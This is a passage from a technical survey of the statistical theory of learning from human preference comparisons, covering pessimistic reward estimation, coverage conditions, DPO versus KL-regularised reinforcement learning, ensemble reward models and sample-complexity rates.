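| $a_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $\hat\theta_1+\hat\theta_2$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | $\hat\theta_1$ |
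| $a_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | $\hat\theta_2$ |

Annotators compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ $n-1$ times, and $a_2$ with $a_3$ once. They never see the best response, $a_4$, but its reward is $\theta_2$, which is also the difference in reward between $a_1$ and $a_2$. Annotators prefer $a_1$ to $a_2$ with probability $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52.5%, so $\hat\theta_2$ approaches 0.1 as the number of labels grows.

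The only data on $\theta_1$ are from the single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. Although $a_3$ is better by 1, the annotator picks $a_2$ with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or 26.9%. When that happens, the only term of the loss that contains $\theta_1$ is $-\log\sigma(\theta_1)$. This term falls as $\theta_1$ rises, so maximum likelihood pushes $\hat\theta_1$ up towards the limit on the length of $\theta$. Any positive $\hat\theta_1$ puts $a_1$ above $a_4$ and $a_2$ above $a_3$, so the greedy policy chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1.

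The length limit, $B=2$, can force $\hat\theta_1$ below zero if nearly all the other labels favour $a_1$, but the chance of this never exceeds about 2%. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.26 for every $n$ above 1. (Zhu and colleagues use a cruder count, which gives 0.13, and state the theorem with 0.1.)

More data never helps because every extra label compares $a_1$ with $a_2$ and gives no information about $\theta_1$. The weighted error still goes to zero because the squared error in $\theta_1$ has a weight of only $1/n$. If annotators had devoted a fixed share of their labels to $a_2$ and $a_3$, the greedy policy would have been fine.

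A large dataset is likely to contain many kinds of response that annotators saw only once or twice, even if nobody set out to collect data this way, and the greedy policy picks the one with the highest score among all the responses. If there were ten bad responses like $a_2$, each with its own feature and each compared with $a_3$ only once, the chance that at least one of them won its comparison would be 96%.

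### Scoring a policy by its worst case

Pessimism replaces the single estimate $\hat\theta$ with all the parameters that the labels leave plausible. Zhu and colleagues start from the error bound for maximum likelihood. Write $\varepsilon_n$ for the right-hand side of that bound, which shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. The confidence set is

$$\Theta_n=\{\theta:\ \|\theta-\hat\theta\|_\Sigma\le\varepsilon_n\},$$

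and it contains $\theta^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The set is an ellipsoid centred on $\hat\theta$, narrow in the directions along which many compared responses differed and long in the others.

They then work out the lowest value that any parameter in the set would give a policy. Without a divergence penalty, a policy's value is the inner product of $\theta^*$ with its average features, $\bar\phi(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[\phi(x,a)]$. A linear function attains its minimum over an ellipsoid on the boundary, which gives

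$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\theta\in\Theta_n}\langle\theta,\bar\phi(\pi)-v\rangle=\langle\hat\theta,\bar\phi(\pi)-v\rangle-\varepsilon_n\,\|\bar\phi(\pi)-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The vector $v$ is a fixed reference, which we can take to be zero for now. The last term penalises poor coverage using the norm $\|u\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}$, which is large when $u$ points in a direction that the comparisons barely cover. If $\Sigma$ is singular, we use $\Sigma+\lambda I$ instead, as before. Because the penalty applies to the policy's average features, uncertainty in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel. The method returns the policy with the highest $\hat J$.

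In the four-response problem, $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $1/n$ and $(n-1)/n$. With 99% certainty and $C=1$, $\varepsilon_n$ is about $48.8/\sqrt n$. The penalty on $a_2$ is $\varepsilon_n\sqrt n$, or about 48.8 for every $n$, and the penalty on $a_1$ is slightly larger. No estimate within the length limit could offset these penalties, so the pessimistic policy never gives either response. There is no penalty on $a_3$, and the penalty on $a_4$ shrinks like $48.8/\sqrt n$. The policy therefore gives $a_3$, losing 0.1, until there are roughly 240,000 labels, and then switches to $a_4$.

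Zhu and colleagues simulated this problem with 10 to 500 labels, repeating each size 100 times. The pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero, but the greedy policy's did not. A confidence set as wide as the one above would have kept the pessimistic policy at $a_3$ at every one of those sizes, so a practical version needs a much narrower set than the theoretical one.

### The guarantee and its limit

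The proof splits the suboptimality gap into three parts. Write $J'(\pi)=\langle\theta^*,\bar\phi(\pi)-v\rangle$, which differs from the true value by a constant. Then

$$J'(\pi^*)-J'(\hat\pi)=\big[J'(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J'(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. So is the last, provided $\theta^*$ lies in the confidence set, because the worst case cannot exceed the truth. Only the error about the best policy remains, and it is at most $2\varepsilon_n\Lambda$, where

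$$\Lambda=\|\bar\phi(\pi^*)-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$$

is the coverage coefficient. Errors about every other policy drop out. For the greedy policy, the last bracket would instead be the overestimate of whichever policy scored highest, which is exactly where the four-response problem does its damage.

The argument also works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$. If the data do not cover the best policy, the learned policy still competes with the best one they do cover. The requirement that the data cover only the policy being compared against is called single-policy coverage, and it is weaker than the full-rank condition.

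Suppose the target policy wrote one of the two responses in every training pair, and $v$ is the average feature vector of the other responses. Then $\Lambda$ is at most 1, apart from sampling error. If the target policy wrote that response in only 1% of pairs, $\Lambda$ can be as high as 10. The number of labels needed grows with $\Lambda^2$, so an increase in $\Lambda$ from 1 to 10 would multiply the number of labels by 100.

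Even with $\Lambda=1$, guaranteeing a gap of 1 requires about 91 million labels for 1,000 features and rewards between −5 and 5. On a dataset the size of Anthropic-HH, $\varepsilon_n$ exceeds any possible difference in reward. The penalty would therefore cancel every improvement for a policy with a coefficient of 1 or more, and the method would keep the policy close to $v$.

No other method can do much better in general. Zhu and colleagues prove that for $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge2$ and $n$ large enough, every learner has a gap of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem with a coverage coefficient of at most $\Lambda$. Their proof uses $d/3$ prompts with three responses each. On each prompt, $a_1$ is either slightly better or slightly worse than $a_2$, and only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the labels involve $a_1$.

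With $d=30$, $\Lambda=4$ and $n=10{,}000$, each prompt has 1,000 labels, of which 125 involve $a_1$. The two possible rewards of $a_1$ are 0.25 apart, but an estimate of its reward from 125 labels has a standard error of about 0.18. Any learner will therefore often choose wrongly, and each mistake loses 0.13 on that prompt.

This lower bound matches the upper bound in $d$, $n$ and $\Lambda$, but not in $\gamma$, because the construction keeps all rewards close to zero, where labels are most informative. The upper bound grows exponentially with the reward range, and the lower bound does not show that this growth is necessary.

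### What the reference vector does

Subtracting $v$ from every feature vector lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, $\langle\theta,v\rangle$, so for any single $\theta$ the ranking of policies, the optimal policy and the suboptimality gap stay the same. The coverage coefficient does change, because it measures how well the data cover the difference between the target policy's features and $v$. In the earlier example with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the subtraction made an infinite coefficient finite.

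The pessimistic policy, however, can depend on $v$, because the amount subtracted varies across the confidence set, which can change the worst-case parameter. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. In their own four-response problem, this is $(1,0)$, the feature vector of $a_2$, which appears in every comparison. The pessimistic policy then picks a response that is certainly no worse than $a_2$. The advantage of $a_3$ and $a_4$ over $a_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, which one label cannot determine, so both receive the large penalty. The policy therefore gives $a_2$ or $a_1$ and loses at least 1 every time, which is worse than the greedy policy. The theorem still holds, because $\Lambda$ is now about $\sqrt n$ and the bound never shrinks.

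A reference is therefore a baseline that the method tends not to leave. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) use the average reward of a reference policy instead of a fixed vector, and prove that the learned policy is at least as good as that policy whenever the confidence set contains the truth. They recommend using the policy that generated one side of the training pairs as the reference. This guarantee is useful if those responses were decent, but in the four-response problem it would ensure only that the learned policy does no worse than a mixture of mostly bad responses.

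### Comparisons of whole trajectories

When annotators compare sequences of actions, Zhu and colleagues sum the features along each trajectory and apply the same method, assuming the learner knows how actions change the situation. The exponent in $\gamma$ then grows with the number of steps, so the bound on the number of labels grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Zhan and colleagues do not assume that the reward is linear. Their confidence set contains every reward function whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum. Their coverage coefficient compares a reward function's error on the target policy, relative to the reference, with its error on the training pairs. For linear rewards, this recovers the earlier result up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, the coefficient is the square root of the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and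 its probability under the data. If the target policy is twice as likely as the data to take the right action at each of 20 steps, this ratio is about a million for the whole trajectory.

Zhan and colleagues prove that the weaker requirement of step-by-step coverage isn't enough in general. Suppose a task has two steps, each offering left or right, and the first choice does not affect the situation at the second. If the data contain only left-left and right-right, both actions appear half the time at each step, so the step-by-step ratio is 2. Yet no number of comparisons can show whether left-right is better than left-left.

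Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that step-by-step coverage is sufficient if the reward is a sum over steps and both trajectories come from one policy that chooses each action from the current situation alone. Such a policy would also produce left-right. The result relies on a lemma from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, which shows that if the error in total reward is small on the data, it is also small on the target policy. How much the error can grow between the two depends only on step-by-step coverage and the number of steps. This helps little with language models that write one token at a time, because the situation at the last token includes all the text before it, so covering the last step is the same as covering the whole response.

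Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, obtain a single-policy guarantee from a record of the actions a person chose, without using comparisons. They write that the convergence result of Zhu and colleagues implicitly assumes sufficient coverage. This fairly describes the result for the greedy policy, but Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic bound requires coverage only of the policy against which the learned policy is measured.

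### Pessimism for neural networks

The main objection is that nobody can compute the confidence set for a neural network. For a reward model with a billion parameters, $\Sigma$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, and the set of plausible parameters would no longer be an ellipsoid. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their bound for nonlinear rewards also contains an error term that does not vanish as $n$ grows. The confidence set in Zhan and colleagues' more general method is easy to define, but finding the policy with the best worst case over it is computationally hard. Developers therefore need a substitute, and the most common is the KL penalty.

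Ensembles estimate the uncertainty directly. A developer trains several reward models and scores each response by the lowest of their rewards, or by their mean minus a multiple of their variance. Taking the lowest reward prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model does not overestimate the reward, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025).

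But the members may all overestimate it. In the four-response problem, reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points would all reach the same wrong $\hat\theta_1$, because the loss is convex. They would therefore give identical scores to the response with the least evidence. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which ensemble members shared failure modes, and in which using the lowest score sometimes worked less well than using the mean when the ensemble was small or its members too similar.

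Hahami and colleagues derive the common rules from one formula, $\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E[e^{-r/\beta}]$, where the expectation is over the members' scores. It approaches the mean for large $\beta$ and the lowest score for small $\beta$. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. They recommend this last form with $\beta$ set to the strength of the KL penalty, so developers have one fewer parameter to tune.

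The normal approximation can fail badly. Suppose eight of ten models score a response at 3 and two score it at −1. With $\beta=0.25$, the exact formula gives −0.6, but the variance rule gives −3.5, far below any model's score. The variance is also hard to estimate, because with five models the relative error is about 71%. The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show which rule produces better policies.

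Ensembles also need a reference point for rewards, because comparisons leave one constant per prompt undetermined. Two models that agree on all comparisons can seem to disagree when their rewards differ only by that constant. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) addresses this in an ensemble of DPO-style policies. It computes a reward from each policy's log-ratios, subtracts that reward's average over other recorded responses to the same prompt, and takes the lowest result across the ensemble.

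A single model can also estimate its own uncertainty. The *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) outputs a mean and a spread for each response, and its training method lowers the reward of uncertain responses. It measures uncertainty relative to the policy's most recent responses. That baseline moves as the policy changes, so an exploit might no longer count as unusually uncertain once the policy uses it often.

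Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the worst case into the reward model. They first fit a reward model in the usual way. They then repeatedly sample several responses to a prompt, take the one with the highest score, and adjust the model to lower that score relative to a reference policy's. A second term in the loss keeps the model consistent with the labels, which serves the same purpose as the confidence set. In the four-response problem, lowering $\hat\theta_1$ would contradict one label, while lowering $\hat\theta_2$ by the same amount would worsen the fit to thousands of labels.

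On a dataset of Reddit summaries, picking the best of several samples with the adjusted reward model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2% without any new labels. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the adjusted reward with no KL penalty. It moved far from the responses in the dataset, and generally matched or outperformed DPO and two more recent methods. They conclude that the KL penalty is too strong for some policies that differ greatly from the data and too weak for others.

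## How staying close to the starting model weakens the coverage needed

The KL penalty takes no account of which rewards are uncertain, but it limits how far any reward, right or wrong, can move the policy. The limit follows from the closed form. A policy trained on a fitted reward $\hat r$ gives response $a$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ under the reference policy. An average lies between the smallest and largest of its values, so if the fitted rewards for a prompt span a range of width $R$,

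$$e^{-R/\beta}\ \le\ \frac{\hat\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\ \le\ e^{R/\beta}.$$

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) base their results in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* on this bound. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.5$, training can multiply a response's probability by at most $e^2\approx7.4$. A response the reference policy gives once in a million times will appear at most once in 135,000 after training, and one it never gives will never appear, whatever its reward. Labelled responses sampled from the reference policy therefore cover every policy that training could return, up to a factor of 7.4.

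### Global coverage and KL-ball coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare two assumptions about data sampled from the reference policy. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{, prompt }x\text{ and response }a.$$

Some policies always give the same response, so this amounts to requiring the reference policy to give every response with probability at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. The constant is therefore at least the number of possible responses, which is about $10^{470}$ for responses of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

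KL-ball coverage requires the same bound, with a constant $C_k$, only for policies whose average divergence $\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})]$ is at most $k$. A policy that gives a response the reference policy never gives has infinite divergence, so the bound need not hold for it.

Song and colleagues warn that a bounded divergence can still allow an exponentially large probability ratio. The divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the policy's own responses, so a response the policy gives only occasionally can have an enormous ratio. For example, a policy with a divergence of 2 can give a response 10% of the time even if the reference policy gives it only once in 12 billion responses. In general, if the divergence is $k$, the ratio for a response the policy gives with probability $p$ can be as large as about $e^{k/p}$.

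Taken literally, KL-ball coverage is hardly weaker than global coverage for a language model that gives every response some probability. If the reference policy gives a response probability $q$, a policy in the ball can give it probability $k/\log(1/q)$. For $q=10^{-470}$ and $k=2$, $C_k$ is only about 540 times smaller than $C_{\text{glo}}$. However, Song and colleagues' proof uses the coverage of only two policies, the optimal one and the trained one. Both coverages are at most $e^{R/\beta}$ if the true and fitted rewards span a range of at most $R$, so this much smaller bound can replace $C_k$.

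### How direct preference optimisation can fail

For a pair with winner $a^+$ and loser $a^-$, the loss that DPO minimises when it fits the policy directly to the labels is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of responses that annotators compared. Song and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an example that has one prompt and three responses, where the reference policy produces only the first two. They assume that the reward implied by DPO's log-ratios has a root-mean-square error of at most $s$ on the reference policy's responses. This assumption is generous because it constrains the overall level of the reward, while comparisons only provide information about differences in reward.

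Now suppose DPO understates the rewards of the first two responses by $s$ each. Their probabilities are then the optimal ones multiplied by $e^{-s/\beta}$. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the third response gets the remainder, which is 18% when $s=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$. The reference policy never gives this response, so the divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity, however small $s$ is. More labels would not help, because the two understated rewards still differ by the right amount. A policy that gave the third response 99% of the time would have the same loss as the optimal policy, provided it gave the other two in the right proportion.

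A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability. If the reference policy gave the third response a probability of one in ten billion, and all three responses had the same reward, the gap in this example would be about 1.85, which is still large for a reward error of 0.1. But the argument shows only that such a policy fits the data, not that gradient descent starting from the reference policy would find it.

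Reinforcement learning on a reward model avoids the problem. Its second stage samples responses from the policy being trained and penalises those that the reference policy would rarely give. The solution has the closed form above, so the third response still has probability zero for any finite score. Song and colleagues must assume that the fitted rewards are bounded, because an infinite score would bring the counterexample back. They consider the assumption realistic because developers usually clip or normalise rewards. Their bound on the gap is then a constant times $C_k\,s$ with $k=R/\beta$, compared with a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\,s$ for DPO.

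This does not contradict the equivalence of the two methods in the linear setting. There, every candidate policy had the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi\rangle/\beta}$, which can't move probability to a response that the reference policy never gives. Shared features can even make DPO's treatment of unlabelled responses useful. Take three responses with features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, true parameter $(1,10)$ and labels on the first two only. The labels reveal that the second response is better than the first by 4.5, and linearity implies that the third is better than the second by the same amount. DPO then correctly favours the response without labels and lowers the probability of both labelled ones. (This corrects an example from Song and colleagues, who print the parameter as $(10,1)$, which makes the third response the worst.)

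In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, DPO and reinforcement learning both raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not in the data. When each of 500 responses had a separate reward and half were labelled, DPO raised the average probability of the unlabelled half without any evidence about their quality.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* compares the methods on policies that are log-linear in fixed features, and neither is always better. The error bound for reinforcement learning depends on the number of reward features, while DPO's depends on the number of policy features, so reinforcement learning has an advantage when the reward is simpler than the policy and labels are scarce. If no linear function matches the true reward, however, reinforcement learning keeps an error that more labels cannot remove, whereas DPO's error continues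 to shrink if $\beta$ is tuned suitably.

### A penalty for DPO

In 2024, Song and colleagues proposed a compromise called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It uses the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty, which it estimates by sampling new responses from the current policy. These responses need neither labels nor a reward model.

They tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO's win rate was 50.5%, against 44.4% for DPO, and the divergence from the reference policy was 49 rather than 69. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 46.4%, against 42.2% for DPO. HyPO's win rates were still below those of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same task. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat data. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after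 DPO and 8.09 after HyPO, so here the penalty prevented damage but brought no improvement. Training took 18 hours with HyPO and three with DPO.

The coverage theory cannot explain the size of these gains. A divergence of 49 means that a typical summary was about $e^{49}$, or $2\times10^{21}$, times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy. HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did, but a bound multiplied by a number that large is still too loose to be useful. Later work found that the bounds are also loose because they treat the gap as proportional to the reward error.

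### Why the penalty speeds up learning

Without a penalty, a small error can reverse the order of two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, and the greedy policy then loses the full 0.1. With a penalty, the optimal policy mixes the responses and sits at a smooth maximum of the objective, where small departures cost almost nothing. To see how little, write $\Delta=\hat r-r$ for the error in the reward. The trained policy is then proportional to $\pi^*e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Putting this into the identity for the suboptimality gap and expanding for small $\Delta$ gives

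$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \approx\ \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big(\Delta(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

The variance correctly removes any error that is the same for all responses to a prompt. For two responses, an error of $\delta$ in the reward difference causes a loss of at most about $\delta^2/(8\beta)$, which is 0.0025 for $\delta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for errors of any size, the gap is at most $\frac1\beta\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$, averaged over the responses of a policy that is optimal for some reward between the true and fitted ones. The ratio limit also applies to that policy, so the gap is at most $e^{R/\beta}s^2/\beta$, where $s$ is the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. For $s=0.01$, $\beta=0.5$ and $R=1$, this bound is 0.0015, while Song and colleagues' bound, with $e^{R/\beta}$ as the coverage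 constant, is about 0.074.

The squared error falls like $1/n$, so the gap does too. The number of labels needed for a gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore grows like $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as many labels instead of a hundred.

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proved the first such bound for KL-regularised RLHF, of order $\max(D^2/\beta^2,\ 1/(\beta\varepsilon))\log N$, where $N$ measures the size of the class of reward functions and $D$ measures how well the reference policy covers all responses. They also showed that no method can do better than $\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ for small $\varepsilon$. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) then used pessimism to obtain the $1/\varepsilon$ rate from fixed data that cover only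 the optimal policy. Their lower bound grows in proportion to the largest ratio $\pi^*(a\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)$, so some dependence on coverage is unavoidable with a KL penalty.

Certain other penalties, such as the chi-squared divergence, avoid the need for a coverage condition. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself over the policy's responses, whereas the KL divergence averages its logarithm, so chi-squared penalises occasional responses with huge ratios more heavily. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove a $1/\varepsilon$ rate for such penalties with no coverage condition and no pessimism. The gap in their result includes the new penalty, so it can't be compared directly with a gap measured under the KL objective.

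For the same reason, the fast rate does not reduce the number of samples needed to find the response with the highest reward. Liu (2026) points out in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that a developer who uses the penalty only to find that response must make $\beta$ very small. With 1,000 equally likely responses and a target of $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\beta$ must be about $\varepsilon/\log 1000$, or 0.0014. Then $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ is about 69,000, more than $1/\varepsilon^2=10{,}000$.

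### Trusting the estimate

In October 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that the $1/\varepsilon$ rate does not require pessimism. They use the ordinary two-stage method without a confidence set, estimating the reward by maximum likelihood and then solving the second stage exactly. They call this greedy, but their policy still randomises among responses, unlike Zhu and colleagues' greedy policy.

For rewards between 0 and 1 that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if the number of labels is at least

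$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\ \frac{C\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $C$ is the largest ratio, over all pairs of responses, of a pair's probability under the reference policy to its frequency in the data. Wu and colleagues call this single-policy coverage, but the policy that the data must cover is the reference policy, not the optimal one. Because every candidate policy is close to the reference policy, data that cover the reference policy cover them all. In Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem, annotators compared $a_2$ with $a_3$ only once. If the reference policy gave all four responses regularly, $C$ would grow in proportion to $n$ and the guarantee would never take effect.

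The exponential factor is the price of dispensing with pessimism, and it rises steeply as the penalty weakens:

| $\beta$ | Largest probability ratio, $e^{1/\beta}$ | Factor in the greedy bound, $\frac6\beta e^{2/\beta+1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 121 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1,781 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.8 million |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 79 billion |

The ratio limit depends on the reward range divided by $\beta$, so a reward range of 10 with $\beta=1$ belongs in the last row. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. In their simulations, the greedy method lost only slightly more than methods that add a bonus for uncertainty. But the simulations had six responses, collected labels during learning, and used $\beta=1$, where the factor was harmless.

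The result extends to general preferences, which may not correspond to any reward. For example, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The target is then the equilibrium of a game in which two policies, each with a KL penalty, compete to have their responses preferred. A policy's gap is its shortfall against the opponent that does best against it. The equilibrium policy has the usual closed form, except that the probability of beating the equilibrium policy replaces the reward, so the ratio limit still holds. This was the first $1/\varepsilon$ rate for general preferences, improving on $1/\varepsilon^2$. However, the constants are much worse, with a factor of 2.3 billion instead of 1,781 at $\beta=0.5$.

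*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) shows that greedy learning can fail when the penalty is weak. In its example, the learner observes whether a response succeeds or fails. Half the time, the reference policy gives one common response, which succeeds with probability ¾. Otherwise it gives one of thousands of rare responses, each of which succeeds with probability ½. Most of these appear in the data once or not at all, and one that succeeded on its only trial has an estimated success probability of 1. If $\beta$ is 1/40 of the payoff, this estimated advantage of ¼ over the common response multiplies the rare response's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The greedy policy therefore puts most of its probability on rare responses that happened to succeed, and loses at least 9% of the payoff on average.

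The data cover the optimal policy well in this example, and a pessimistic method succeeds. Song and colleagues conjectured that covering the optimal policy is not enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The example confirms this for observed rewards but not for comparisons. The example depends on having about as many rare responses as trials, each with its own reward. Language-model datasets rarely contain the same response twice, but shared features may let a reward model learn about one response from another.

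### Strong and weak penalties

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, determine the best possible rates for a problem with $S$ prompts and $A$ responses to each, where every response has a separate reward. The learner sees noisy rewards, not comparisons, for $n$ responses sampled from the reference policy. Write $C^*$ for the largest ratio between the optimal and reference probabilities. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable gap in the worst case is

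$$\min\left\{\frac{SAC^*}{\beta n},\ \sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}}\right\}.$$

The first term applies when the penalty is strong and the second when it is weak. The two terms are equal at $\beta=\sqrt{SAC^*/n}$, which is 0.1 with 100 prompts, ten responses each, $C^*=5$ and 500,000 samples. In this example, ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap is 0.02 for $\beta=0.5$ and 0.1 for any $\beta$ below 0.1. Equivalently, reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes about $SAC^*/(\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\})$ samples.

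A simple pessimistic method attains these rates. It averages the observed rewards of each response, subtracts an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, and puts the result into the closed form. With pessimism, weakening the penalty increases the data needed in proportion to $1/\beta$, but only until $\beta$ falls to $\varepsilon$. The coverage constant $C^*$ can also grow, but it never exceeds $e^{1/\beta}$ for rewards between 0 and 1.

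Under a strong penalty, learning is hard because the optimal policy gives many responses appreciable probability, and errors in all their rewards add up. Under a weak penalty, the hardest problems have several equally good responses. Even a tiny penalty makes the optimal policy spread its probability over all of them, which keeps $C^*$ low although the learner must still rule out many bad responses. Earlier lower bounds used problems with a single best response and missed a factor of $\sqrt A$.

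### When actions have random consequences

A language model's choice of token completely determines its next situation, but an agent in an unpredictable environment also has to learn where its actions lead. In a paper on sharp sample complexity, Liu studies this problem for a learner that can try any action in any situation as often as it likes. With $K$ pairs of situation and action and an effective horizon of $H$ steps, Liu proves that about $KH^3/(\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\})$ samples are necessary and sufficient for small $\varepsilon$. As in the bandit problem, the number of samples needed changes from scaling as $1/\varepsilon^2$ to scaling as $1/\varepsilon$ once $\varepsilon$ falls below $\beta$. The factor $H^3$ arises because the agent can revisit a situation, and an error about that situation counts at every visit. If no uncertain situation can recur, the asymptotic number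 of samples grows only like $H^2$.

With fixed data, coverage matters again. Liu's offline paper proves a lower bound of order $KCH^3/(\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\})$, where $C$ now measures how well the data cover the situations and actions of the optimal policy. A pessimistic method matches this bound, up to logarithmic factors, when $\beta\ge1.4H$. With rewards of at most 1 per step, that penalty is so strong that the optimal policy can at most roughly double the starting model's probability of any action.

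Random consequences also weaken the guarantee that data from the reference policy cover the optimal one. With deterministic transitions and a fixed number of steps $H$, the optimal policy gives any trajectory at most $e^{H/\beta}$ times its reference probability. With random transitions, the ratio can grow without limit. Liu proves instead that an event with probability $p$ under the optimal policy has probability at least

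$$e^{-2.75H/\beta}\,p^{\,1+6H/\beta}$$

under the reference policy. For $\beta=6H$, an event that happens 1% of the time under the optimal policy happens at least 0.006% of the time in the reference data. For $\beta=H$, the guarantee falls below one in $10^{15}$. The true loss of coverage may be much smaller. Liu's worst examples for $\beta\ge H$ show that the exponent must grow in proportion to $H/\beta$, but they establish a coefficient of only about 0.045, against 6 in the guarantee.

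## The view that comparisons should be collected from the policy being trained

The results so far concern how well a given set of comparisons covers a good policy. A learner that can request new labels during training can also improve that coverage. Feng and Fu (2025) point out in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* that active exploration avoids the coverage assumption needed to learn from a fixed dataset. The simplest method is on-policy collection, in which the learner samples pairs of responses from the policy it is training, requests labels on them, updates the policy and repeats.

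### Why each batch improves the next

Kim and colleagues measure coverage by how much the features of a policy's responses vary. They study policies of the form $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi\rangle}$, where $\theta$ is now the reward parameter divided by $\beta$, and define the feature covariance of a policy as

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(\phi(x,a)-\bar\phi_\pi(x))(\phi(x,a)-\bar\phi_\pi(x))^\top\big],$$

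where $\bar\phi_\pi(x)$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses to $x$. (If both responses in every pair come from $\pi$, the matrix $\Sigma$ of the earlier sections is twice $V(\pi)$, apart from sampling error.) The coverage of the optimal policy by $\pi$ is the smallest $c$ for which

$$v^\top V(\pi^*)\,v\ \le\ c\;v^\top V(\pi)\,v\quad\text{for every direction }v.$$

A large value means that the responses from $\pi$ hardly vary along some direction in which the optimal policy's responses do.

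Suppose one prompt has two responses, whose features are 1 and 0. The starting model gives the better response 1% of the time and the optimal policy gives it 50% of the time. The covariances are 0.0099 and 0.25, so the coverage is 25. Two responses sampled from the starting model differ only 2% of the time, and a label on two identical responses carries no information. With $\beta=0.5$, the true difference in reward is 2.3, and annotators prefer the better response 91% of the time.

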